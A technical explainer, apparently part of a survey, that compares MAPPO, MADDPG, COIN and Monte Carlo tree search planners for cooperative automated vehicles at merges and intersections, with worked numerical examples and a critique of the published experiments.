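Suppose an update raises the probability of braking from 0.20 to 0.30, a ratio of 1.5. If the advantage is 2 and ε is 0.2, the first term is 1.5 × 2 = 3.0 and the second is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, so the objective uses the smaller value, 2.4. That value stays the same for any probability above 0.24, so this sample contributes no gradient beyond that point.

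If the advantage were −2, the terms would be −3.0 and −2.4, and the objective would use the smaller, −3.0. Clipping does not reduce the penalty here, because the update has made a bad action more likely and later updates should reverse that increase.

The limit applies to each vehicle separately. With ε = 0.2, if eight vehicles each make their action 20% more likely, their joint action becomes 1.2⁸, or about 4.3, times as likely. With ε = 0.05, the factor is about 1.5. In their StarCraft II tests, Yu and colleagues found that ε values of 0.2 and above often led to worse policies, while 0.05 slowed learning but gave steadier results. They suggest that small updates help because each agent's partners change less.

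The objective also includes a small bonus for randomness, which keeps the actor trying different actions. The critic learns by reducing the squared difference between its estimate and the observed return. Yu and colleagues rescale these returns to a standard range as training proceeds. In their tests, this often improved performance and never reduced it. Rescaling should be useful on an open road with a summed reward, because the size of the return changes with the number of vehicles.

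### What a critic without actions can teach

At the merge from the first section, MAPPO can learn the convention that QMIX's mixing network cannot represent reliably. With small steps from an even start, A ends up going and B yielding, as they do when each vehicle has its own reward. But both vehicles learn to yield before A starts to go. If they have almost stopped trying Go by then, a batch may contain too few examples to show that Go has become worthwhile.

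The critic receives the state but not the actions, so when all vehicles share one reward and one state, they all get the same advantage at a given step. If vehicle A brakes for no reason while vehicle B merges perfectly, both actions become more likely. The error averages out over many samples, but the noise grows with the number of vehicles. Saleh Abadi and colleagues also say that a critic that receives only the state can stabilise learning, but that working out each agent's contribution takes a critic that also receives the joint action.

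A central critic does not always help. Yu and colleagues compared MAPPO with independent PPO, in which the critic sees only one agent's observation. The two methods did about equally well on most StarCraft maps. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, the methods scored the same with two players, but with five players MAPPO scored 23.0 and independent PPO scored 20.8.

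The form of the critic's input also affected performance. Joining all the agents' observations into one list worked badly, especially on maps with many agents. A general description of the scene worked better, and adding the agent's own observation to it improved results further. In traffic, the joined list would also contain duplicates, because a car that five CAVs can see would appear in it five times.

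### MADDPG: following the critic's slope

In MADDPG, or multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient, vehicle i has an actor μ_i(o_i) that outputs one action, such as an acceleration of 0.5 m/s², instead of a list of probabilities. Each vehicle also has its own critic, Q_i(x, a_1, …, a_N). Here x usually contains every vehicle's observation, and a_1 to a_N are all their actions. The actor changes its weights θ_i in the direction

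∇J = average of ∇_θ μ_i(o_i) · ∇_a Q_i(x, a_1, …, a_N)

The second factor is the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to the vehicle's own action. The first gives the change in the weights that moves the action in the direction that increases this estimate.

Suppose the critic has learned that two cars merge best when A accelerates by 2 m/s² more than B:

Q = 5 − (a_A − a_B − 2)²

The current accelerations are a_A = 0.5 and a_B = 0, which give Q = 2.75. The slope of Q is +3 with respect to A's acceleration and −3 with respect to B's. If each car changes its acceleration by 0.1 times its slope, A accelerates at 0.8, B brakes at 0.3, and Q rises to 4.19. Each car therefore gets its own direction of change, whereas MAPPO's shared advantage would only measure whether the pair had done better or worse than usual.

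Large steps can still go wrong. If only one car changed, moving by 0.5 times its slope would be exactly right. When both cars do this, each corrects the whole error, so the difference becomes 3.5 and Q is 2.75 again.

### MADDPG: reusing old experience

The algorithm saves each step in a replay buffer, a store of past experience that held up to a million entries in Lowe and colleagues' experiments. An entry contains all the observations before and after the step, all the actions and all the rewards. Training draws random entries and reduces the squared difference between Q_i and the target

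y = r_i + γQ_i′(x′, μ_1′(o_1′), …, μ_N′(o_N′))

Q_i′ and μ′ are slowly changing copies of the critic and actor networks, and they serve the same purpose as the second copy in QMIX. Random noise added to the actors' outputs makes the vehicles explore.

Old entries in MADDPG's replay buffer remain useful because they include every vehicle's action. Suppose vehicle 2 used to brake at a merge and now accelerates. If a critic receives only vehicle 1's action, the same action in the same place now appears to lead to different results. MADDPG's critic also receives vehicle 2's action, so the old entry is still a correct example of what happens when vehicle 2 brakes. Later rewards, however, depend on how the vehicles drive now, so the critic's target uses recent copies of the actors to choose the next actions.

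Discrete actions need an adjustment, because "change left" has no slope. For discrete messages between agents, Lowe and colleagues used the Gumbel-Softmax estimator, which also works for lane changes. The actor gives each action k a score l_k, the algorithm adds a random number g_k, and a softmax turns the results into weights:

y_k = exp((l_k + g_k)/τ) / Σ_j exp((l_j + g_j)/τ)

When τ is small, the action with the highest total gets a weight near 1 and the rest get weights near 0. The critic receives these weights, which are differentiable, as the action. However, it may have to evaluate mixtures such as 0.8 "keep lane" and 0.2 "change left", which no car can carry out.

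Lowe and colleagues tested the central critic in simple two-dimensional worlds. In one, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the target, and a listener has to go there. The listener trained with MADDPG reached the target 84% of the time, compared with 32% for the same algorithm with separate critics. Without the central critic, the listener learned to ignore the speaker and wait in the middle.

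### The differences that matter in traffic

| | MAPPO | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's input | the state, often with one vehicle's observation | every observation and every action |
| Old data | a few passes, then discarded | stored and reused |
| Actions | discrete or continuous | continuous, or discrete with Gumbel-Softmax |
| Reward | one for the team | one for each vehicle |

The input to each MADDPG critic grows with the number of CAVs. If an observation has 32 numbers and an action has nine, each critic has 164 inputs with four CAVs and 328 with eight. Every CAV has its own critic, so the total number of inputs across all critics rises from 656 to 2,624. Lowe and colleagues list the growth of each critic's input as a weakness and suggest a critic that considers only nearby agents. The input to MAPPO's critic also grows if the state lists every vehicle, but one critic can serve all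 of them.

MADDPG keeps old data in a replay buffer, so it can learn many times from one near-collision. Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO got worse when it reused a batch too often, and they recommend at most ten passes over each batch on hard tasks. But on an open road, MADDPG's buffer mixes entries with three, five and eight CAVs, so each entry has to record which ones were present. The buffer may also contain driving from an earlier stage of training, when crashes cleared the road sooner and traffic was lighter.

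MADDPG and MAPPO can both control acceleration continuously. MADDPG outputs a precise value directly, while MAPPO outputs the mean and spread of a distribution and draws the acceleration from it. But Yu and colleagues tested MAPPO only with discrete actions.

The last row of the table, on rewards, describes the original papers, and later versions differ. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) uses a separate critic for each agent in both algorithms, which lets MAPPO handle individual rewards as well.

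With a team reward, training has to count the value of the remaining traffic towards a departing CAV's last action, as MA-POCA does. Leaving this value out of MAPPO's advantage can create a large false penalty. Suppose the critic's estimate is 11 just before the exit and 12 just after, and the reward is 0.5. With γ = 0.99, the one-step advantage is 1.38, but it becomes −10.5 if the software replaces the 12 with zero.

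MADDPG has another problem because its critic's target requires a next action from every vehicle, including any that have left. This calls for padding or a critic that accepts any number of vehicles. If each vehicle has its own actor, as in the original MADDPG, a new arrival also starts with an untrained actor. Sharing parameters among the actors avoids this.

### MAPPO with shared intentions

*Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues, 2021) combined several ideas that later studies reused. Its automated vehicles share one network, receive local rewards, and cannot choose actions that a mask marks as invalid or unsafe. Training moves from easier to harder traffic across three densities. The communication links between vehicles can change over time, which is a weaker condition than a changing set of players.

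*MAPPO-PIS* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adopted the gradual training for its own merge. (This is a different group from the Guo and colleagues who applied QMIX to an intersection.) Each CAV chooses one of five actions: change lanes left, change lanes right, speed up, slow down or cruise. It then works out the path it would follow over the next eight steps and shares it with the other CAVs. A safety module checks these paths, starting with those of vehicles near the end of the ramp. If a path conflicts with another vehicle's, the module replaces the action with the one that keeps the largest gap.

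Guo and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds and tested it in 30 scenes. The easy scenes have one to three CAVs and as many human drivers, and the hard ones have three to six of each. MAA2C is a simpler actor-critic method without clipping, and MAACKTR limits its updates differently from MAPPO.

| Method | Reward, easy | Reward, hard | Collision rate, hard | Speed, hard (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
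| MAPPO-PIS | 73.5 | 33.3 | 0.01 | 21.6 |
| MAPPO | 44.0 | −36.6 | 0.03 | 23.6 |
| MAACKTR | −2.9 | −17.1 | 0.02 | 18.7 |
| MAA2C | 36.3 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 13.8 |

Plain MAPPO had the highest reward of the three standard algorithms in easy traffic but the lowest in hard traffic, where it drove fastest and crashed most. When human drivers had different styles, its collision rate in hard traffic rose to 0.09, compared with 0.04 for MAPPO-PIS.

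The collision rate is the share of time steps with a collision, so small numbers are misleading. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps unless a crash ends it, and crashes happen halfway through on average. A rate of 0.01 would mean that about two thirds of episodes end in a crash. The rates can rank the methods but do not show that any of them is safe. The text also gives MAPPO-PIS's collision rate in hard traffic as 0.02 in one place.

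It is unclear how much the shared intentions contributed. Guo and colleagues removed the intentions and the safety module together, and none of the other methods had a safety module. A module that predicted the CAVs' paths from their positions and speeds might have prevented many of the same crashes.

The number of CAVs varies between episodes, but Guo and colleagues place them all on the road at the start of each episode and describe no later arrivals.

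### MADDPG with attention and priorities

Liu, Hang and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Decision-Making for CAVs at Unsignalized Intersections*, trained exactly four CAVs, one from each direction, among a varying number of human drivers. Each CAV has its own reward: 5 for arriving, −10 for a collision, and a term for speed. Their method adds two things to MADDPG:

- The actor uses attention to combine the data about surrounding vehicles.
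- A safety inspector ranks the vehicles by how much attention the CAVs pay them, predicts their paths over five steps, and changes an action if another would lead to fewer conflicts.

The ranking works as an order of priority. Liu and colleagues describe it as level-k reasoning, but no vehicle reasons about what another expects it to do.

They ran 100 tests of each version. A test succeeds if all four CAVs arrive without a collision.

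| Version | Success | Time between vehicles at a conflict point (s) |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 44% | 1.72 |
| With attention | 72% | 1.96 |
| With attention and the safety inspector | 86% | 3.59 |

The last column shows the time between one vehicle leaving a conflict point and the next reaching it, in traffic with mixed driving styles. The inspector nearly doubled this time, while attention made a larger difference to the success rate than the inspector did. Plain MADDPG had the highest speed and the most abrupt acceleration. The full method also succeeded in 84.5% of tests at a two-lane intersection and 82.0% at a three-lane one. It succeeded in 83.1% of tests when four automotive control units ran the policies and a simulator supplied the traffic.

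Even the best version failed in one test out of seven. The comparison includes only versions of MADDPG, so it shows that the additions help MADDPG but can't show whether MADDPG is the right starting point. No CAV joins during an episode, which ends once all four CAVs have arrived.

Safety modules like these fit MADDPG more easily than MAPPO. Suppose the actor chooses "accelerate" 90% of the time and the module usually changes it to "brake". MAPPO's calculations assume that the recorded actions occur as often as the actor's probabilities imply, so they go wrong if braking is treated as the actor's choice. MADDPG's critic can learn from whatever the vehicles did, and Liu and colleagues store the corrected actions in the buffer.

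### COIN: a relative of MADDPG

COIN, published by Zhang and colleagues in March 2026, also follows the MADDPG approach. It trains a deterministic actor that outputs steering and throttle, using a replay buffer and a critic that receives every vehicle's actions. Training pushes the actor toward actions that the critic rates highly, including those it overrates. To counter this, the learning algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the target, adds noise to the target's actions, and updates the actor less often than the critics.

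The actor in COIN maximises

Q_own(o_i, a_i) + Q_team(o_i, a_i, everyone else's states and actions) − baseline

In COIN, subtracting the baseline does not change the actor's update, according to Zhang and colleagues' formula. The actor learns from the slope with respect to vehicle i's action, a_i, and the baseline does not contain a_i, so its slope is zero. Information about the vehicle's contribution therefore has to come from the slope of Q_team, although Zhang and colleagues say the baseline isolates that contribution. The baseline would make a difference in a method like MAPPO, which multiplies by the advantage itself.

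That critic seems to matter. COIN's success rate at the intersection fell from 88.8% to 81.9% without its graph attention network, which combines information from all the vehicles, and to 84.7% without the component that models how pairs of vehicles affect each other. With the full method, 3.9% of vehicles collided, compared with 16.4% for CoPO and 21.8% for TD3 using only each vehicle's own reward.

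In the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested the central critic by itself by running PPO both with a separate critic for each vehicle and with a central critic that combines information from all the vehicles. The central critic lowered the success rate from 70.0% to 65.7% at the intersection and from 71.5% to 70.1% at the bottleneck, but raised it from 67.0% to 71.6% at the roundabout. These differences are small compared with the variation between test episodes. Giving the critic more information did not reliably help here, and it did not in most of Yu and colleagues' StarCraft tests either.

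In COIN's tests, as in CoPO's, a new vehicle replaces each one that reaches its destination, so vehicles enter and leave but their number stays fairly steady. Zhang and colleagues trained with 30 vehicles at the intersection and also tested other starting numbers without retraining. The success rate stayed above 90% with fewer than 24 vehicles and fell to 84% with 36.

### Is one algorithm better for driving?

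The three studies differ in almost everything that could affect a comparison:

| | MAPPO-PIS | Liu and colleagues | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | merge | intersection | intersection, roundabout, bottleneck |
| Controlled vehicles | 1 to 6 | 4 | 20 to 40 |
| Later arrivals | none described | none | yes |
| Human drivers | yes | yes | no |
| Action | one of five manoeuvres | accelerate or decelerate | steering and throttle |
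| Compared with | MAPPO, MAACKTR, MAA2C | versions of MADDPG | versions of PPO and TD3, CoPO, TraCo |

None of them compares MAPPO with MADDPG, and the success rates of 86% and 88.8% are not comparable because the first was measured among human drivers and the second in a scene without any.

Yu and colleagues compared the two algorithms on tasks other than driving, with an equally large hyperparameter search for each. On three cooperative tasks in Lowe and colleagues' two-dimensional worlds, MAPPO did at least about as well as MADDPG, and better on the speaker-listener task. This is good evidence against the older belief that PPO needs far more data than algorithms like MADDPG. But the number of agents was fixed, and all agents shared a reward.

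In COIN's experiments, by contrast, TD3 beat PPO in all three scenes when each vehicle was trained only on its own reward, by 16 points at the bottleneck. This may be because steering and throttle are continuous. The settings may also explain it, since Zhang and colleagues ran PPO with those published for CoPO and TD3 with commonly used ones, and did not report tuning the two equally.

Additions to an algorithm made a larger difference than these gaps. Attention and the safety inspector raised MADDPG's success by 42 points, and shared intentions with a safety module raised MAPPO's reward in hard traffic from −36.6 to 33.3. A study that gives such additions only to its own method can make either algorithm look better. A fair test would use the same safety checks, rewards, actions and tuning effort for both algorithms, and let the number of vehicles rise and fall within an episode.

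## How does Monte Carlo tree search plan for several vehicles at once?

QMIX, MAPPO and MADDPG do most of their computing during training, and afterwards each decision takes one quick pass through a network. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) needs no training, but before every decision it simulates many possible futures from the current traffic and picks the action that led to the best results.

A tree records the futures tried so far. The root is the current state, each branch is a joint action, and each node is the state that follows. With four CAVs, the root has 6,561 branches, and there are about 43 million two-step plans. A search has time for only a few hundred or a few thousand simulations, so it has to choose them well.

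### One pass through the tree

The standard algorithm, as Wen, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Bringing Diversity to Autonomous Vehicles*, describe it, repeats four steps:

1. **Selection:** Starting at the root, follow the branch with the highest score at each node until reaching a node with untried actions.
2. **Expansion:** Try one of those actions and add the resulting state to the tree.
3. **Simulation:** Continue from there with random or rule-based actions until the planning horizon. This is also called a rollout.
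4. **Backing up:** Add the result to the average of every node on the path back to the root.

The score in the first step is an upper confidence bound:

score = Q + c √(ln N / n)

Here Q is the branch's average result so far, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the number of visits to the node above. The second term is large for branches with few tries, and the constant c sets the weight of that term.

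Suppose the search has made 20 passes at the merge from the first section, with results scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and c = 0.5:

| Joint action (A, B) | Tries | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, Yield | 10 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Yield, Go | 7 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Yield, Yield | 2 | 0.45 | 1.06 |
| Go, Go | 1 | 0.00 | 0.87 |

The next pass tries (Yield, Yield), even though two other joint actions have better averages, because it has been tried only twice and its average is still unreliable. If the result is 0.3, its average falls to 0.40 and its score to 0.90, and the search returns to (Go, Yield). When time runs out, the vehicles carry out the first-step joint action with the best average, or in some versions the one with the most tries.

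### A simulator for every decision

MCTS needs a traffic simulator while the vehicles are driving, whereas learned policies need one only during training. The simulator also has to run much faster than real time. If a decision is due within 0.1 seconds and the search simulates 200 futures of three seconds each in steps of 0.1 seconds, it has about 17 microseconds for each of the 6,000 simulated steps.

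The simulator also has to start from the true traffic state and predict what human drivers will do. But the search can start with whatever vehicles are present, without retraining or a fixed number of inputs.

### Kurzer's planners for vehicles that exchange no messages

Karl Kurzer and his colleagues in Karlsruhe published two planners in 2018 for vehicles that cannot communicate with one another. Each CAV runs its own search and assumes that the others are willing to cooperate. The search values each vehicle's outcome as its own reward plus λ times the sum of the other vehicles' rewards, with λ between 0 and 1.

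The planners also score each simulated vehicle's actions separately instead of scoring joint actions. Each action's score is an average over whatever the other vehicles did when it was tried. With nine actions each, four vehicles then need 36 scores at a node instead of 6,561. The weakness is that averaging treats the other vehicles' choices as chance. At the merge, Go therefore scores higher in A's search only if the simulated B yields more than about 92% of the time, the same threshold as in the first section.

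Kurzer, Zhou and Zöllner (2018), in *Decentralized Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Hierarchical Monte Carlo Tree Search*, grouped short actions into four longer manoeuvres: overtaking, merging, making room and reaching the desired speed. The designer specifies only when a manoeuvre can start and when it ends, and the search works out the steps between. They compared this hierarchical search with an ordinary one in a scene where two cars had to squeeze past parked vehicles. The ordinary search achieved higher rewards with few iterations (passes through the tree), but the hierarchical search did better above about 100 iterations.

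The ordinary search did worse when it looked further ahead, because long random simulations nearly always end in a crash. Almost every action therefore looked bad, and the car braked to a standstill.

Kurzer, Engelhorn and Zöllner (2018), in *Decentralized Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search*, let a vehicle choose any change of speed and sideways position. Since a search cannot try infinitely many actions, it starts with a few and adds more as it visits a state more often. Each result also counts towards similar actions of the same vehicle. If a and a′ are two actions, the weight is

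K(a, a′) = exp(−γ ‖a − a′‖²)

where γ is a constant that sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, not the discount factor. The parallel-update method discussed below is based on a similar idea.

They tested it in two scenes. The merging car nearly stopped when it planned as if the others would hold their speed. It merged with little braking when it planned as if they would cooperate, but the other cars in that simulation did make room.

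Two years later, Kurzer, Fechner and Zöllner (2020), in *Accelerating Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Learned Heuristics*, trained a neural network on about 1.3 million actions from earlier searches. The network suggests which actions to try. They tested the search in 15 types of scene, with 100 runs of each for the plain version and 50 with the network. The table gives the average percentage of runs without a collision, using the network only for the first step of each plan:

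| Iterations per decision | Search alone | Search with network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 67 |
| 500 | 59 | 76 |
| 2,000 | 69 | 80 |
| 8,000 | 78 | 79 |

The averages combine scenes with very different results. The plain search solved some scenes almost every time with 100 iterations, while in another its success rate rose from 2% to 97% as the number of iterations increased. The network helped most when time was short. With 8,000 iterations it could make results worse, and in one scene it reduced the success rate from 97% to 38%. The test used the same 15 types of scene the network was trained on, so it does not show whether the network's suggestions help in unfamiliar traffic.

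### Deciding one vehicle after another

Many planners reduce the number of action combinations to compare by deciding for one vehicle at a time, in order of priority. With four CAVs and nine actions each, this takes 36 comparisons per step. *TrafficMCTS* (2023) describes setting priorities this way as the prevailing approach to joint decisions with MCTS.

At an intersection, the search can look for the best passing order and leave the speeds to a simpler calculation. In *Cooperative Driving at Unsignalized Intersections Using Tree Search* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), each node is the beginning of a passing order. For example, node CB means that car C goes first and car B second. Each simulation completes the order with a rule that favours early arrivals, and a short calculation then gives every car's arrival time and the total delay.

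With 20 cars on four single-lane roads, there were nearly 10 billion possible orders. In a tenth of a second, the search found the 648th best order. First-come-first-served ranked near the middle, at about 4.6 billion. In 20-minute simulations with 450 vehicles per hour per lane on larger roads, the search reduced the average delay from 41.7 to 4.9 seconds and let through 1,766 vehicles instead of 1,205. All vehicles were automated, communicated perfectly and stayed in their lanes.

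Human drivers may not follow such an order, so *Recognize then Resolve* (2025) estimates their intentions and penalises orders that conflict with those intentions.

Planning in sequence can miss manoeuvres in which one vehicle gives something up for another. Take a main-road car that can keep its speed or slow down, and a ramp car that can wait or merge, with these team rewards:

| | Ramp car waits | Ramp car merges |
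|---|---|---|
| **Main-road car keeps speed** | 1.1 | −100 |
| **Main-road car slows** | 0.8 | 1.4 |

Suppose the planner decides for the main-road car first and assumes that the ramp car will wait. Keeping speed earns 1.1 and slowing earns 0.8, so the main-road car keeps its speed, and the ramp car then has to wait. Deciding for the ramp car first leads to the same result if the planner assumes that the main-road car will keep its speed. A joint search finds the better plan, in which the main-road car slows and the ramp car merges, earning 1.4.

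Wen and colleagues similarly object that low-priority vehicles only react to what the planner has already decided for the others. Their search removes impossible or unsafe combinations of actions, then scores the rest. In their example with two controlled cars and five actions each, four of the 25 combinations are left to score.

Other planners also search jointly, but over fewer vehicles. *TrafficMCTS* splits traffic into groups that are likely to interact. Two groups of four CAVs, searched separately, have a total of 13,122 joint actions, compared with 43 million for all eight together. *Modeling and Testing Multi-Agent Traffic Rules within Interactive Behavior Planning* (2020) describes searching over the actions of some vehicles while a fixed model drives the rest. Both methods depend on correctly guessing which vehicles affect one another.

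### The parallel-update search

In *A Value Based Parallel Update MCTS Method for Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision Making*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2024) search the joint actions directly and try to learn more from each simulation. Their model is a Markov game with a fixed set of CAVs, a limited number of steps and a total reward for the group. The road is 300 metres long and has three lanes in one direction. A central coordinator knows every vehicle's position, speed and destination, and the CAVs always follow its instructions.

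The value of a joint action is a discounted average of the reward per step instead of a total:

Q = Σ_k γ^k r_{t+k} / Σ_k γ^k

The parallel update treats actions with the same lane choice as similar because, over a tenth of a second, speeding up is hardly more dangerous than holding speed. Han and colleagues calculate that for two cars 20 metres apart at ordinary city speeds, the time-to-collision differs by less than 15% between the two actions.

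Suppose four CAVs are on the road, and CAVs 1 and 2 crash because both move into the same gap. CAVs 3 and 4 can each still take any of nine actions, so 81 of the 6,561 joint actions include the pair of actions that caused the crash. If CAVs 3 and 4 cannot affect the crash, all 81 lead to it. When an ordinary search simulates one of these joint actions, it records the crash for that one only and may waste simulations on the other 80.

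The published rule covers many more joint actions. When one vehicle's action is dangerous, the rule includes every joint action in which that vehicle makes the same lane choice, whatever its speed and whatever the other vehicles do. With four CAVs, that would be 3 × 9³ = 2,187 joint actions, a third of the total.

Han and colleagues apply the rule to an example with two CAVs. Both accelerate and change left, which proves dangerous for CAV 1. CAV 1 changes left in 27 joint actions. They exclude the three in which CAV 1 brakes and CAV 2 holds its speed, because braking might prevent the crash, so the update covers the other 24. But CAV 1 also brakes in six of those 24, and the same argument applies to them.

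The search applies the result at full weight to the joint action that led to the crash, and at a weight of 0.01 to each similar joint action. It updates similar actions only if they branch from the same node, and only after a dangerous result.

At the merge, the rule also lowers the estimated value of the best joint action, (Go, Yield). After (Go, Go) crashes, (Go, Yield) also receives the crash value of −100, because A takes the same action in both. This value has a weight of only 0.01, so one direct try with a result of 10 raises the average to (0.01 × −100 + 10)/1.01 = 8.9. But before that first try, the low value makes the search less likely to choose (Go, Yield).

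### The preference for efficient actions

The method also favours actions that look efficient before the search has tried them. Its selection score is

Q + c p √(ln N / (1 + n))

where p is the action's share of the immediate reward for speed and lane keeping, summed over all the available joint actions. A vehicle earns 10 for accelerating, or for holding its speed above 28 m/s, and 2 for keeping its lane. With two CAVs below that speed, accelerating in lane earns 24 if both do it, out of 648 for all 81 joint actions. That gives p = 3.7%, three times the average. If both brake while changing lanes, p is zero.

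This preference makes it harder to undo a mistaken warning. Han and colleagues set c to 21. Without the preference, p is 1, and after 200 visits the second term adds 48 to an untried action's score. With the preference, p averages 1/81 and the term adds only about 0.6. A crash between two of the six vehicles carries a penalty of about 17 in a single step, so the full method may never return to an action that received a warning, even if it is safe. Han and colleagues describe the parallel update as a softer form of pruning (cutting branches from the tree), but combined with the preference it may work almost like a ban.

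### What the parallel-update experiments found

Han and colleagues tested two CAVs among four human drivers in 200 random scenes. One CAV had to reach a point halfway along the road, and the other had to move to the right-hand lane and exit. The search ran 200 simulations for every tenth of a second of driving, and running more brought little improvement. They compared the search with a standard search, versions with only the parallel update or only the preference, MADDPG, and vehicles that followed the same rules as the simulated human drivers.

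Each addition had a different effect:

- The standard search had fewer collisions than MADDPG, but fewer vehicles reached their destinations. In one scene, its first 18 simulations all ended in collisions.
- With only the parallel update, there were six collisions in all the tests. The search also looked more than twice as many steps ahead on average.
- With only the preference, the traffic score (the average reward per step) rose by 8.4%, mainly because the vehicles drove faster, but safety and arrivals got worse.
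- With both, the traffic score was 12.4% higher than with the rule-based vehicles, and there were 89% fewer collisions than with MADDPG. About 92% of vehicles reached their destinations.

The full method was the best overall compromise but probably not the safest. Han and colleagues report an average of 0.15 vehicles in collisions per run. Over 200 runs that would be 30 vehicles, or about 15 two-car crashes, compared with four collisions for the rule-based vehicles.

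In one scene, the joint search found a way for one CAV to help another. The first CAV needed to exit but was stuck in the right-hand lane behind one human driver, with another human driver beside it. The second CAV, ahead in the middle lane, braked and made the human driver behind it slow down too, which opened a gap for the first CAV to change lanes. In the other three versions of the search, the second CAV drove on and the first stayed stuck.

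The search has an advantage over MADDPG in this comparison because it plans in a copy of the simulator used for the test. Its model of human drivers therefore follows the same rules as the drivers in the test, although their actions include some randomness. Han and colleagues acknowledge that real drivers vary more, that messages can arrive late, and that their method offers no formal guarantee of safety.

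### When vehicles arrive during the plan

All six vehicles are present from the start in these tests. On an open road, the set of joint actions can change partway down the tree. For example, a CAV that enters after ten simulated steps multiplies the number of branches at every later node by nine. When arrivals are random, the same joint action can also lead to states with different sets of active vehicles, and the tree needs a separate node for each of these states.

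New vehicles often arrive even within a short planning horizon. If one CAV arrives every four seconds on average, independently at each step, the chance of at least one arrival in the next three seconds is about 53%. A new vehicle may be too far back to affect the current decision, though, so a planner can often let a simple driving rule control it for the rest of the plan. The simulator can add vehicles during a rollout, so the rollouts need no special treatment.

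Arrivals also reduce the benefit of reusing the tree. After each decision, Han and colleagues keep the part of the tree below the chosen joint action and start the next search from it. If a new CAV has entered, none of the saved joint actions includes an action for it. The planner can discard the tree or use the old values as rough first estimates for each of the new CAV's nine actions.

Planners that search passing orders can account for a new vehicle by restarting the search, as Xu and colleagues do every two seconds. *Comparison of Cooperative Driving Strategies for CAVs at Signal-Free Intersections* (2020) contrasts this with a method that keeps the old order and looks for the best place to insert the new vehicle. Insertion takes less computation but cannot correct an order that the new vehicle has made inefficient.

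*Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (2019) adapted MCTS to agents that enter and leave by modelling only some of an agent's neighbours. The method also counts how many agents of each type take each action, without tracking which ones. For eight identical agents with nine actions, this reduces the number of combinations from 43 million to 12,870. This counting suits cars less well, because it usually matters which car brakes.

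### Computing time per decision

When the search has a time limit, it should be judged by how good its plan is when time runs out. Xu and colleagues found that most of the improvement came within the first 1,000 nodes, which usually took less than a tenth of a second on a personal computer. But their tree contains passing orders, and each simulation needs only a short calculation. Han and colleagues run a full traffic simulation for each rollout and do not report computing time, so it is unclear whether 200 rollouts would fit into their decision interval of a tenth of a second.

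*Hierarchical Multi-Agent MCTS for Safety-Critical Coordination in Mixed-Autonomy Roundabouts* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a decision for four CAVs took about 58 milliseconds, within the 200-millisecond planning interval. Lin and colleagues estimate that six to eight CAVs would be possible, assuming that computation time grows in proportion to their number, but their worst-case formula grows exponentially. Removing unsafe branches reduces the search only by a factor of about 1.4, so larger groups would need to be tested directly.

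A neural network can guide the search, but running it takes time. The network in Kurzer and colleagues' 2020 planner takes up to 5 milliseconds per pass, so using it in each of 500 iterations could take 2.5 seconds.

The search also needs more computation as the number of CAVs grows. In *Policy Optimality Measurement for Multi-Vehicle Decision-Making*, Han, Zhang and Meng (2026) use the parallel-update search with 1,200 rollouts as a benchmark for learned policies, on a road that vehicles enter and leave. With four CAVs, 1,200 rollouts are too few to try each of the 6,561 first joint actions even once, so the result depends heavily on the warnings and preferences that guide the search.

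### When human drivers differ from the model

The search selects plans that work in simulation, so it can choose one that depends on a mistake in its traffic model. In the scene with the stuck CAV, the plan works only if the human driver slows down behind the braking car. A driver who changes lanes instead may close the gap.

Lin and colleagues tested three models of human drivers in their planner, with four CAVs and four human-driven vehicles at a two-lane roundabout:

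| Model of human drivers | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Exact car-following rule, no uncertainty | 0% |
| Same uncertainty in both lanes | 11% |
| More uncertainty in the outer lane | 2% |

The exact rule did best because the simulated drivers followed it. Lin and colleagues argue that it would leave no margin for real drivers. This is plausible, but none of the three tests included drivers who broke the rule. The 11% shows that extra caution can also cause crashes, which Lin and colleagues attribute to hesitation and deadlock.

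Frequent replanning corrects some errors in predicting other drivers. Kurzer and colleagues tested their hierarchical planner, which assumed that other drivers would cooperate, against an oncoming car that held a constant speed whatever the CAV did. A parked vehicle blocked the CAV's lane. The CAV sped up and passed the obstacle first when the oncoming car was slow, and waited when the oncoming car was fast. The two cars started 190 metres apart, which gave the planner time to correct its plan. In dense traffic, a CAV may have less than a second to do so.

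## Why do rewards struggle to tell driving actions apart, and what helps?

QMIX, MAPPO, MADDPG and tree search all choose actions by comparing rewards, and at ten decisions a second the rewards for different actions can be almost equal. *Hybrid Differential Reward*, by Han and colleagues, gives the example of a car that accelerates at 1 m/s². After a tenth of a second, it is only ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.005 metres ahead of a car that holds its speed. A reward that depends on the next state is therefore nearly the same for both actions, and a human driver braking can change it by much more than the choice of action does. Han and colleagues call this problem vanishing reward differences.

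This problem affects lane choices less. An earlier version of the work, *A Differentiated Reward Method for Reinforcement Learning based Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Decision-Making Algorithms* (Han, Zhang and Meng, 2025), models a lane change as a jump to the next lane within one step, so changing lanes and staying in lane lead to clearly different states.

### Long-run values are close together too

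Similar immediate rewards would matter less if the actions led to very different futures. But an action that lasts a tenth of a second changes the future only slightly, because the next action can undo it. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved that

Q(s, a) = V(s) + O(δt)

Here δt is the time between decisions, and O(δt) is a difference that shrinks at least in proportion to δt when rewards are measured per second. As δt approaches zero, every action's Q-value approaches V(s), so Q no longer ranks the actions.

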